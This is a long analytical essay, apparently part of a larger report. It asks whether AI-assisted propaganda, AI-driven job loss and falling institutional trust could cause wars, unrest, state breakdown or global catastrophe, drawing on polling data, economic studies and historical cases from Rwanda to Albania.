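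These killings therefore fit poorly with the theory that lies spread among ordinary people until society stops working. Vaccine refusal fits it better, because people can refuse a vaccine without anyone ordering them to. So in a pandemic, AI propaganda might do most harm by influencing the public, while in a conflict it might do most harm by helping leaders who already intend to use violence.

### Could a fake start a war?

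In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on social media that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. He was responding to a false news story in which an Israeli minister threatened to destroy Pakistan. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the exchange went no further. The false story provoked a threat from a senior minister in a nuclear-armed state, but this was still very far from a missile launch.

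A fake could do more damage in a crisis by using up the time leaders have to think. Suppose a government has 20 minutes to respond to reports of an attack, and its analysts need five minutes to check each one, so they can check four. If a forger releases eight convincing fakes at once, at least four reports will go unchecked, and one of those may be real. India and Pakistan may have even less time, because a missile can travel between them in minutes.

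Fakes could also create public pressure on leaders. For example, a realistic fake video of soldiers executing prisoners might be released after a border clash. The government may know within an hour that the video is false, but angry voters who distrust the government may not believe its denial. A prime minister who fears looking weak might then order an attack that the evidence doesn't justify.

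Governments have some protection against both problems. They can check claims against radar, satellite images and intercepted messages, and can contact the other side directly. A convincing fake video of a missile launch wouldn't come with a matching radar signal. Intelligence analysts are also more alert to deception than most people scrolling through their phones, because they expect an enemy to attempt it.

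Errors inside these trusted systems are probably more dangerous than public fakes. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A hacker who could insert false signals into such a system would be a much greater threat than someone who posted a fake video, though breaking into the system would also be much harder.

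Secure channels and professional analysts also didn't stop false information from contributing to the Iraq war. The American and British governments justified their 2003 invasion largely by saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. The false information came from governments and their intelligence agencies. Historians still disagree about whether the American government would have invaded anyway.

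Recent wars provide little evidence that public fakes change the course of a conflict. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, people shared a doctored video in which a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit to losing two jets. Some Indian television channels also wrongly reported an attack on the port of Karachi. But the fighting had already begun, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Fakes also spread during the 2026 war in Iran. Rumours and forgeries are common in wars, so finding them in these two doesn't show that they caused or prolonged either one.

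The fact that fakes have not yet caused a nuclear war is only weak reassurance, because a single one could be catastrophic. If fakes added a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war to each serious crisis between nuclear powers, there would still be about a 98% chance of getting through 20 crises without fakes causing one. The record so far is therefore compatible with a risk that would be well worth reducing.

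### Herbert Lin's argument

Herbert Lin (2019) makes the boldest claim in this debate, that information warfare is an existential threat in its own right. He fears a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic government, and hostility to Enlightenment values undermines civilisation around the world.

The organisation behind the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself, adopted only his weaker claim, that corrupted information makes other dangers worse. In the statement quoted by MAHB, it describes nuclear war and climate change as the existential dangers and information warfare as a "threat multiplier".

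The stronger claim needs another step. Losing democracy would be terrible, but humanity survived for most of its history without democracy or Enlightenment values. Lin could correctly reply that those societies didn't have nuclear weapons, but then nuclear weapons would cause the catastrophe, and information warfare would again be a multiplier.

He could instead argue that the dystopia would become a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Information warfare might help to create such a tyranny, but the tyranny would also have to defeat every rival government and then survive its own leaders' deaths and mistakes. Confusion alone seems unlikely to achieve this, since a population that believes nothing is hard to organise. The argument would be more plausible if it involved surveillance and military force as well as propaganda.

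### What would it take to reach a global catastrophe?

The table compares the estimates above with two of the thresholds for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths and 800 million (10% of the world's population). It uses the highest estimates for Facebook and RTLM, and assumes that low trust caused the extra infections.

| Case | Deaths attributed to information or distrust | Times larger to reach 10 million | Times larger to reach 800 million |
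|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical vaccine stories on Facebook | 14,000 | 700 | 57,000 |
| RTLM in Rwanda | 100,000 | 100 | 8,000 |
| Low trust in government during Covid-19 | 1.5 million | 7 | 530 |
| Low trust in other people during Covid-19 | 4.6 million | 2 | 170 |

Distrust during a pandemic comes closest to causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and a deadlier virus could bring it much closer without any further loss of trust. If Covid-19 had infected the same number of people but killed ten times as many, about 110 million would have died. Low trust in government would then account for about 15 million of those deaths, which is above the lower threshold.

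This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of distrust, because people who see their neighbours dying may stay at home out of fear even if they don't trust the health ministry. But fear could also make them flee the city and take the virus with them, or attack the doctors they blame for it.

The higher threshold of 800 million deaths is much harder to reach. Danish levels of trust in government would have prevented about 430 million infections. Even if all of them had been fatal, the deaths would have reached only about half the threshold. Danish levels of trust in other people would have prevented about 1.3 billion infections, and roughly 60% of those would have had to be fatal to reach 800 million deaths. A more contagious virus could infect more people, but trust might then make less difference.

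Comparing death tolls with a threshold can also make distrust look more decisive than it is. On these estimates, Covid-19 had killed about 11 million people by September 2021, and would have killed just under 10 million with Danish levels of trust in government. Low trust would have moved the pandemic across the lower threshold of 10 million deaths by that date. But crossing that threshold makes no particular difference to the families involved or to whether governments survive. In the terms of the earlier risk calculation, distrust raised the death toll by about 15%, far short of doubling it.

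AI would be responsible for only part of any such effect. If it widened the gap between each country's level of trust and Denmark's by a tenth, and deaths rose in proportion, a pandemic like Covid-19 would kill about 150,000 more people over 21 months. That would be one of the worst harms AI has caused, but only 1.5% of the lower threshold. The death toll would reach catastrophic scale only if AI reduced trust far more than any experiment has found, or if a much more dangerous virus arrived while trust was low.

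AI might remove some of the practical limits on propaganda that encourages mass killing. Myanmar's army needed people to run its secret pages, whereas AI could run thousands of them and answer every comment. But the army could already reach millions, so it isn't clear that a lack of writers limited its propaganda. Rwanda's militias did most of their recruiting face to face. A chatbot can now hold that type of conversation with far more people than any recruiter could, but it can't threaten them in person, and many of the men Straus surveyed said they had joined because they were afraid of the people who came to recruit them.

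## Could job loss from AI lead to unrest and state breakdown?

People can lose trust in institutions because they have become poorer, even if everything they read is true. Someone who loses a good job to AI and can't find another may conclude that the government has failed to protect them, and better fact-checking wouldn't change their mind. Bales's polycrisis model treats this as a separate way for AI to weaken society. The full argument has six steps:

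1. AI takes over work that people used to do, and some of them lose their jobs or accept lower pay.
2. Workers receive a smaller share of national income, and the owners of companies receive more.
3. Graduates can't find the careers that their degrees seemed to promise.
4. Many people stop believing in the bargain under which they work, pay taxes and obey the law, and the state gives them security and a fair chance.
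5. They protest, riot or vote for parties that promise to overturn the system.
6. The government loses revenue and authority, so it handles later crises badly.

Each step can happen without the next, and even the last falls well short of collapse.

### Turchin's surplus elites

Peter Turchin has the best-known theory of how such pressures build up. His *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory* lists three of them: falling living standards for ordinary people, a weakening state and "elite overproduction", meaning that more people want powerful or prestigious positions than society can provide. Disappointed elites are dangerous because they have the education, money and contacts to lead other discontented people. *Structural-Demographic Theory* compares revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a sudden event releases it.

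AI could add to the surplus by eliminating jobs. If 120 people compete for 100 good professional jobs, 20 will miss out. If AI cuts 20 of those jobs, the number who miss out doubles to 40. A blog post, Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025), reports that Turchin counts AI's effect on professionals among the pressures that are getting worse.

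In 2010 Turchin forecast that the United States would become unstable around 2020, a year that brought mass protests and a bitterly disputed election. He says in Mother Jones' *An Academic’s Grand Unified Theory on Why Things Are Getting Worse* (2024) that the forecast was a way to test his theory and "not a prophecy". The forecast was correct, but one success is limited evidence. Suppose you thought the theory had a 20% chance of being right, and that instability around 2020 was 80% likely if it was right and 40% likely if it was wrong. The successful forecast should then raise your 20% to 33%.

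The historical evidence is also thin. In *Research Program*, Turchin describes a 50-year cycle of American political violence with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Three peaks are too few to establish a cycle, and a regular one should have produced another around 1820, when American politics was unusually calm. Turchin told Mother Jones that he and others had built the theory on about two dozen cases. Many were societies such as ancient Rome and medieval England, which had no unemployment benefits or universal suffrage.

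Critics also object to the idea of surplus elites. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls Turchin's thesis "conceptually confused and empirically false". One difficulty is that the number of aspiring elites depends on the definition. America has tens of millions if every graduate counts, but far fewer if only would-be senators and chief executives do. A researcher who can choose the definition in hindsight can find a surplus before almost any period of unrest.

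### Who gets the gains?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes most people richer only if it creates new tasks for workers instead of just replacing them, and if workers have enough power, through unions and elections, to claim some of the gains. They fear that companies are using AI mainly to replace and monitor workers, which would increase inequality and weaken democracy.

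Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, draw their most important warning from the early Industrial Revolution in Britain. They cite estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%. Working hours rose by 20%, so pay per hour fell by about 5%. The share of income going to profits doubled.

Most British workers gained almost nothing for sixty years, and the Luddites and other workers rioted, but the state survived and later gave more people the vote. This is only partly reassuring, because the government used soldiers against the Luddites and most of the population had no vote to lose.

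### Robots and radical votes

Industrial robots provide a more recent test. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in Western Europe from the late 1990s to 2016. It estimated each person's exposure to robots by combining the region's mix of jobs before robots arrived, how easily machines could do the work, and how fast the country adopted robots.

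According to a summary from Bocconi University, where the three worked, a voter more exposed than 75% of people was 3.5 percentage points more likely to support a radical-right party than one more exposed than only 25%. Average support for these parties was about 5%, so the gap is roughly the difference between 3% and 7%, and most highly exposed people still voted for other parties. The more exposed voters were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. This supports the idea that economic insecurity lowers political trust even without false information.

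Frey and his co-authors found that in the 2016 American presidential election, Donald Trump's gain over the previous Republican candidate was 1.3 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of growth in exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points after adjusting for other differences and comparing only counties in the same state. Their preferred method, which uses each area's mix of industries in 1980 to isolate the effect of robots, gives about 0.9 points.

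An effect of this size can decide a close election. Frey and colleagues calculated that Trump would have lost Michigan if exposure to robots had grown by 10% less, and the presidency if it had hardly grown at all. But the calculation is fragile, because when they measured robot adoption using European factories, the fully adjusted estimate became five times larger but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

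People who lose their jobs may withdraw from politics rather than rebel. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* describes a study of Germany, Switzerland and Britain by the political scientist Thomas Kurer. Workers who had lost or left routine jobs tended to support left-wing parties but were 6% to 15% more likely to abstain. Those who kept routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right, perhaps because they feared losing their place in society. Mass unemployment could therefore lead to resignation as well as unrest, and anger might peak while most people still have work.

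### Spending cuts and unrest

In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth used *New York Times* reports to count riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. When government spending was rising, the average country had fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year. After cuts of more than 3% of national income it had 2.7, and after cuts of 5% or more it had about four. Small cuts and higher taxes made no difference.

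Recessions had a weaker effect on unrest than government spending cuts. In a country of ten million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, raising the cuts from 1% to 10% of national income increases the predicted number of incidents from 0.1 to 1. If the cuts stay at 1% but the economy shrinks by 10%, the predicted number rises only to 0.27. This suggests that job losses from AI would be much more dangerous if governments responded by cutting support.

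Most of the additional incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes, and states can survive many of these. The most turbulent case in the data is Italy in 1947, which had 38 incidents, including 19 riots and seven general strikes, yet adopted a democratic constitution at the end of that year.

Germany between the wars is the important exception. It had five attempts to overthrow the government in 1923 alone, and its democracy fell ten years later, during the Great Depression. *Climate of Hate* cites a finding that unemployed Germans tended to vote for the Nazis or the Communists in 1932, though another study found no such pattern in the 1930 election. American democracy survived the Depression, even though unemployment reached about a quarter of the workforce. Germany's democracy was only 14 years old, and many of the country's judges, generals and politicians had never accepted it.

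The German case also gives us reason to fear a strong state under extremist control, whereas the six-step argument ends with a weak one. The Nazis took over a working army, police force and civil service, and used them to start a war in which tens of millions died.

No rich democracy has collapsed because of industrial robots or post-war austerity, but these shocks were much smaller than the one some people expect from AI. They are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a third of office workers lost their jobs.

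### Jobs for graduates in 2026

Graduates looking for their first job are worth watching because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Many blame AI for their difficulties. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate whose applications, about 450 in all, had led to 19 interviews but no offers. Unemployment was higher among new graduates than among all workers, but economists weren't sure that AI was the reason.

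The best recent test, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no clear effect. It used American government survey data up to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates that summer was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

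Before the summer, Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, warned that new graduates could face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu quote his warning, but their data show it hadn't come true by August.

There are some reasons for caution about this result. Unemployment in 2026 was somewhat related to how easily people in an occupation could work remotely. Remote jobs mostly involve computers, so AI could be responsible, but companies can also move these jobs abroad. A survey of the whole population includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a small rise in their unemployment. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) notes that the result differs from that of a recent Stanford study. Both could be right if companies hire fewer beginners for jobs that AI can do and the graduates find other work, possibly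 for less pay.

So AI has barely begun to cause job losses, the first step in the argument, among the group that many people expected it to hurt first. This is weak evidence about 2030, because AI systems are improving quickly and companies are still learning to use them.

### Anger about AI

Public anger about AI grew much faster than unemployment in 2026, and much of it was about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That is roughly as many as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

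Europeans have also protested against data centers. Xinhua's *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026) describes marches in Warsaw and Dublin in November, and more than 200 arrests after protesters entered a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam. The protesters mainly complained about electricity, water, land, noise and who benefits. One Polish campaigner said residents learned of a project only when the fences and excavators arrived. Their complaint is partly about a broken bargain between citizens and the state, but few seem to be protesting because AI took their jobs.

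*Beyond Misuse*, an article in a counterterrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, describes two attacks in April 2026. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The suspect had written that AI would probably cause human extinction. Neither attack appears to have been about unemployment.

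Local officials have also faced threats, and police have arrested residents at public meetings, according to Gliha and Freeman's *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (2026). But the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that two attacks don't amount to a unified movement.

*Beyond Misuse* suggests why AI might cause more violence. When software replaces a worker or rejects a benefits claim, the victim often can't identify anyone who made the decision, so their anger may turn towards whoever is visible, such as a famous executive or the councillor who approved a building. The article presents this as a theory and explicitly doesn't predict how much violence will follow. It argues that grievances have tended to become violent when people suffer real harm and also believe they have no legitimate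 way to put it right.

### What could stop the sequence

Opponents of data centres have legitimate ways to act, and they often win. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) reports that New York passed a statewide moratorium on data centres, and that lawmakers had proposed moratoriums in 14 states by the end of March. More than 500 towns restrict construction, according to *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* (Tom's Hardware). Two researchers who spoke to The National (2026) warned against treating such opposition as extremism, and one said listening to people's concerns could reduce the risk of violence.

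An earlier version of the austerity study, Ponticelli and Voth (2011), found that governments quickly reversed spending cuts that had caused unrest. In these cases, unrest led governments to correct a policy before the damage could build up. Governments may find it harder to provide relief from job losses, though. Even a town that can refuse permission for a building can't easily stop local employers from using AI that runs on computers somewhere else.

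New work could also replace the old. Frey's team point out that telephone operators and dockers lost their jobs to machines in twentieth-century America, but most workers moved into better-paid ones. But the new jobs often go to different people. When factories destroyed the cloth trade in Northamptonshire, many weavers became farm labourers on much lower pay.

Slow change gives people more time to adjust. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation can shrink by 2% a year without anyone losing a job. An occupation that halves in five years shrinks by about 13% a year, so even after retirements, employers would have to dismiss roughly one worker in ten every year.

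Finally, governments could compensate the workers who lose out. Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the European robot study, says that companies adopting robots tend to be successful, so in principle they produce the money for redistribution. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and the government takes a third of them in tax. If AI shifts a fifth of wages to profits and the government doesn't tax those additional profits, it loses revenue worth 4% of national income. Ponticelli and Voth found about twice as much unrest with spending cuts in that range. Taxing the additional profits at one-third would avoid the cuts, but compensating the workers would require more revenue.

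This is much easier for a country where the companies making the profits are based. If workers in Kenya or Portugal lose their jobs to a model owned in California, their governments lose the tax on their wages and may have little power to tax the profits.

### Why AI could be worse than robots

Robots mainly replaced factory workers, and companies had to buy and install each machine. AI can do mental work in many occupations, and a company can give it to thousands of employees through software they already use. A displaced bookkeeper might once have retrained as a paralegal, but AI could be reducing the number of both jobs at the same time. If so, many educated people could be unable to find new work by changing occupations, all at once, which is the situation Turchin considers most dangerous.

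Many companies will still adopt AI slowly, because they have to reorganise their work, meet legal requirements and check for mistakes. As of summer 2026, employment data are consistent with both slow adoption and a delay before a rapid change.

AI could also weaken workers' bargaining power, which Acemoglu and Johnson consider essential for sharing the gains. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do most of their work, the employer can wait out a strike, and the government loses less tax during it. Workers would still have their votes but would have lost one of the main ways earlier generations won higher wages and the right to vote.

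If workers lost power, the state would not necessarily become more likely to break down. Ponticelli and Voth's count of unrest includes general strikes, which might become rarer if they no longer achieved anything. The government could become more stable while most people became poorer and less able to influence it. That outcome would be closer to the extreme concentration of power that Bales describes than to state collapse.

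## Can large societies survive with little trust?

Lost trust could cause a catastrophe only if large societies need trust to survive. The United States is evidence against this view. In almost every poll since 1974, fewer than half of Americans have said they usually trust the federal government, and the exceptions all came within about a year of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The country has had serious political trouble in that time, but it hasn't come close to collapse.

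### The long fall in American trust

*Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles polls by the Pew Research Center and others since 1958. The table shows the share of Americans in some of those polls who trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time".

| Poll | Share who trusted the government |
|---|---|
| December 1958 | 73% |
| October 1964 | 77% |
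| December 1974 | 36% |
| October 1980 | 25% |
| November 1985 | 49% |
| June 1994 | 17% |
| October 2001 | 60% |
| May 2022 | 20% |
| September 2025 | 17% |

The largest fall, from 77% to 25%, took place between 1964 and 1980, before Facebook existed (it launched in 2004) and during the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and a struggling economy. The latest figure is the same as one from 1994. It is three points lower than in the last poll before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that found trust at 20% or more, a difference small enough that it could be polling error.

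Social media could still have prevented a recovery. Trust rose in the mid-1980s and again in the late 1990s, but it has stayed at about 30% or below since mid-2007. The financial crisis began at about the same time, so we can't tell from the polls whether the crisis or social media was responsible.

The question also partly measures whether people like the president. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as a Republican president replaced a Democrat, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. Someone who reports low trust because their party lost the last election might still obey a flood warning.

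Americans have also become more trusting at the start of emergencies. Trust in the government rose from 31% in January 2001 to 60% that October, and it was ten points higher in April 2020 than a year earlier. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) reports a similar rise in 2020 for other institutions, especially the medical system and public schools. Low trust before a disaster therefore doesn't determine how people will respond to it. But the 2020 rise soon disappeared, even though the pandemic lasted for years.

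In June 2026, average confidence in the 14 institutions that Gallup tracks was 27%, one point above the record low. It has fallen in several steep drops since 1979, usually with a partial recovery after each. This pattern looks more like the result of repeated shocks than of a loss of trust that keeps causing further loss.

### Parliaments and police

The American figures are a poor guide to other countries. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combines 3,377 sets of survey results from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. It separates trust in representative institutions, such as parliaments and governments, from trust in the bodies that carry out decisions, such as the police and the civil service.

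Valgarðsson and colleagues conclude that people in the world's democracies have lost trust in elected politicians but not in the state as a whole. Between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliaments fell by about 9 percentage points and trust in governments by about 7, while trust in the civil service rose by about 5 points and trust in the police by about 13. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies and rose in six, though most showed no clear trend.

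This is fairly good news for the quarantined city, where residents would deal with police officers and civil servants far more often than with members of parliament. But Valgarðsson's team worry about democracy, because an aspiring autocrat could use trusted state bodies to get around distrusted elected ones.

Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), based on surveys in over 140 countries, finds that typical confidence in courts, armies, banks and elections is higher than 20 years ago, and that confidence in national governments is about the same. The United States, Britain and France are exceptions, which may explain why so many English-language writers believe confidence is falling worldwide.

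The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gallup's data begin in 2006 and include autocracies, where people may be afraid to criticise the government. In the most democratic countries, Gallup found that confidence in government rose from 35% in 2012 to 47% in 2025. Some of the loss of trust that Valgarðsson's team measured probably came from the 2008 financial crisis and has since been recovered.

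The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed trust in government as chatbots came into wide use. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026) reports that, in the countries that took part every time, 43.2% of people trusted their national government in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. There is no sign of a general fall, although AI could have done harm that something else offset. In 2025, most people trusted their national government in only eight of the 33 member countries surveyed, so most of these countries already manage without majority trust.

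### What low trust costs

Economists are more interested in *social trust*, the belief that most people can be trusted. Where it is low, shopkeepers refuse credit, firms hire relatives instead of better-qualified strangers, and business partners pay lawyers to plan for every possible betrayal.

Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, tried to measure how much low trust reduces a country's income. Rich countries tend to have more social trust, but wealth might make people trusting rather than the other way round, and comparable surveys go back only to the 1980s. To address both problems, they studied Americans whose families had come from 24 countries and regions. Parents pass some of their trust on to their children, so trust among the descendants of people who left Italy early in the twentieth century should partly reflect how trusting Italians were then. Algan and Cahuc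 compared changes in this inherited trust with changes in the home countries' incomes between 1935 and 2000.

"Inherited Trust and Growth" (Algan and Cahuc, 2010) estimated that if people had inherited as much trust as Swedes, average incomes in 2000 would have been 17% higher in Italy, 59% higher in Mexico and 69% higher in Russia. If Italy's gap built up evenly between 1935 and 2000, low trust slowed its growth by about 0.24 percentage points a year. That is a large loss in the long run, but Italy still became one of the world's richest countries.

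Even this estimate may be too high. *Inherited Trust and Growth – Comment* (Müller, Uslaner and Torgler, 2012) pointed out that the figures for 1935 mostly rely on tiny samples. *A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"* (Eder, 2018) found that the time lags for trust and for earlier income didn't match. When Eder made them match, trust had no significant effect on income. The original method also implies that African incomes would have been about six and a half times as high with Swedish levels of trust, which is hard to believe. So we can't be confident that low trust slows growth by much.

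There is better evidence that distrustful people cooperate less with the state. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) combined 61 studies covering more than 3.5 million observations and found that political trust was weakly to moderately related to obeying rules, voting and supporting policies. These are mostly correlations, so part of the relationship may have other causes.

When fewer people cooperate, the state has to pay for more enforcement. Suppose a country has ten million taxpayers, and each inspector can pursue 500 tax cheats a year. If 1% cheat, the country needs 200 inspectors to pursue them all. If 20% cheat, it needs 4,000, and it has less revenue to pay them with. It will probably let most cheats go and spend less on roads, schools and hospitals. Poor services then give people another reason to distrust the government.

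### How distrustful countries keep going

Despite these costs, countries can have low trust for generations. *Trust in public institutions*, from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, notes that large differences in trust between countries tend to persist. In the World Values Survey, fewer than one in ten Brazilians and Colombians say that most people can be trusted, compared with about seven in ten Norwegians. Brazil and Colombia have high rates of violent crime and very unequal incomes, but they hold elections, collect taxes and run national vaccination campaigns.

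Some researchers think distrust can last even longer. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that African ethnic groups that lost more people to the slave trade were still less trusting more than a century later. This result is now in doubt because Zanella (2025), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, couldn't reproduce some of their central findings with newer survey data.

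Large societies can function with little trust because they have substitutes for personal trust. A customer who pays cash for bread doesn't need the baker to trust them. A landlord who doubts a tenant can ask for a deposit and go to court if the tenant damages the flat. A driver who thinks all politicians are crooks still stops at red lights, because otherwise the police might stop them or another car might hit them.

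These substitutes require people to believe that banknotes will keep their value and that courts will enforce contracts. But when people lose faith in one system, they often move to another. Hyperinflation made Zimbabwe's currency almost worthless in 2008, and Zimbabweans switched to American dollars and South African rand. The collapse wiped out many people's savings, but the same party stayed in power.

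A government can use force to rule millions of people who distrust it, but only while its soldiers and police obey orders. Its survival may therefore depend more on trust among a few hundred thousand soldiers and police than on trust among the rest of the population.

### What their survival can't rule out

Survivorship bias may make low trust look safer than it is. Pollsters rarely work in countries whose governments have broken down, so places such as Somalia in the 1990s are missing from most of the data.

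Most countries that have survived with little trust have had a long time to adapt to it. Brazilians who grow up expecting strangers to cheat them learn to take precautions. Norwegians would have fewer such habits to rely on if they suddenly stopped trusting each other.

Albania shows how much harm a sudden loss of trust can do. By early 1997, about two-thirds of the population had put money into pyramid schemes, which paid early investors with money from later ones. When the schemes failed, people blamed the government for tolerating them. Rioters took over much of the south, soldiers deserted, crowds looted the army's weapons, and about 2,000 people died.

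Albania recovered quickly, but it had help from neighbours that were still functioning normally. An Italian-led force of several thousand soldiers arrived in April, voters elected a new government that summer, and the economy was growing again the next year. If trust fell everywhere at once, there might be no country with soldiers, money or medicine to spare. There is no historical test of this, although the differences between countries in the surveys suggest that a simultaneous fall is unlikely.

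Sudden falls are also hard to predict. The economist Timur Kuran used the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe to explain why. Suppose ten people hate their government but hide it. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the second person will join only when two others are protesting, the protest stops at one person. An opinion poll would give almost the same results in both cases, even if everyone answered honestly.

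AI could set off such a chain by making discontent look more common than it is, or prevent one by making it look rarer. But the revolutions of 1989 mostly replaced dictatorships with better governments, so a sudden loss of support isn't always a disaster.

### What past collapses suggest

Researchers have no opinion polls from ancient Rome, so they infer what people believed from taxes, coins, ruins and the writings of a small elite. Two of the best-known general accounts of collapse treat loss of belief as a secondary factor.

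The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and canals. Each addition eventually brings less benefit for its cost. Once the best land is irrigated, new canals water land that is hardly worth farming. When people keep paying more for smaller benefits, they have little reason to support the system, and a shock it would once have survived can destroy it.

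Rome's early conquests paid for themselves, but the later empire had to defend long borders out of taxes. Emperors kept reducing the silver in the coins, which was below 5% by about 270. The coins became nearly worthless, but the western half of the empire lasted about two more centuries. Some overtaxed Romans eventually welcomed the invaders. In Tainter's account, people lost faith in the empire because it had become a bad bargain. He rejects theories that blame collapse on moral decay, partly because they depend on the historian's own values.

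Luke Kemp, who also led the *Climate Endgame* paper, puts more emphasis on inequality in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on hundreds of societies over about 5,000 years. He uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by force. He argues that as inequality grows, elites compete for power, take more from everyone else and corrupt the institutions that hold the society together. A drought, an epidemic or an invasion then brings down the weakened society.

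If Tainter and Kemp are right, loss of shared belief is mainly a symptom of high costs, inequality and conflict among elites. It can still speed up a collapse, because people who no longer believe in a state stop paying taxes and fighting for it. But their work gives little support to the idea that false information could destroy an otherwise healthy society. The evidence is too weak to rule this out, because researchers choose their cases with hindsight and know very little about what most people in those societies thought.

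Kemp also argues that many ordinary people were better off after their rulers fell, and that people in Europe grew taller after the end of Roman rule. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse because states now have nuclear weapons, most people don't know how to grow their own food, and the same trade and financial networks connect nearly every country.

### Does distrust destroy democracy?

A distrustful country could have poor government, lose its democracy or collapse. The evidence is strongest for poor government. Distrustful people comply less with rules, and less trusting countries had more Covid-19 infections, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for democratic breakdown is weaker, and there is almost no evidence that distrust by itself has made a large state collapse.

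Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2026), in *Does political trust strengthen democracy?*, tested whether changes in trust came before changes in the quality of democracy in 62 countries between 1992 and 2022. Across all the countries, they found little sign of an effect beyond the first year. In countries that were already strong democracies, raising trust by one standard deviation improved the democracy score by about 0.08 standard deviations two years later. The gap between a basic democracy with fair elections and one that also protects courts and civil liberties is more than one standard deviation, so a large fall in trust would move a country less than a tenth of that distance.

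Averages could hide a few severe cases. In Brazil, trust fell sharply after 2010, and the quality of democracy began to decline around 2015. The Loop's *Does political trust strengthen democracy?* describes a similar sequence in Hungary. But Croatia became more democratic around 2000 while trust was falling. Brazil also had a deep recession and a corruption scandal, which could have damaged both trust and democracy. The study leaves out many poor and unstable countries, where the effect might differ.

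Valgarðsson (2026) describes three rival theories that could explain such cases. Falling trust might erode democracy by alienating people from it. It might strengthen democracy, because critical citizens demand reforms. Or it might be a warning sign of danger but not the cause.

Which of these theories is right matters a great deal for AI. Most of the distrust in these studies probably had something to do with how governments behaved. If distrust is only a warning sign, AI that made people distrust a competent government would do little direct harm, though people might then ignore warnings about real problems. If distrust itself does the damage, AI could harm a democracy whose government had done nothing wrong.

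Researchers can't yet say which theory is right. The chapter *The macro-consequences of political trust* (2026) says the expected effects of low trust, including the breakdown of regimes, have "barely been put to the test". *Trust and Democracy* (Devine, 2026) examines four ways distrust might weaken democracy and finds problems with each. The best-supported one is that distrustful people vote for populists, some of whom then weaken the courts and the press. But the link between distrust and populist voting fades once populists are in government, and their voters become more trusting as democracy declines.

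Trust measured in surveys could rise while a democracy is failing. In Gallup's 2025 data, typical confidence in the national government was 62% in autocracies and 47% in the most democratic countries. Fear of criticising the government probably explains part of the gap. A government that controls the news and jails its critics can still score higher on trust than an honest one.

### Would a lasting dictatorship be a catastrophe?

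If one country became a dictatorship, it would be terrible for many of its people but usually wouldn't be a global catastrophe, though it could lead to one. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the government took grain based on those figures, and few people dared to contradict them. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, above the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it.

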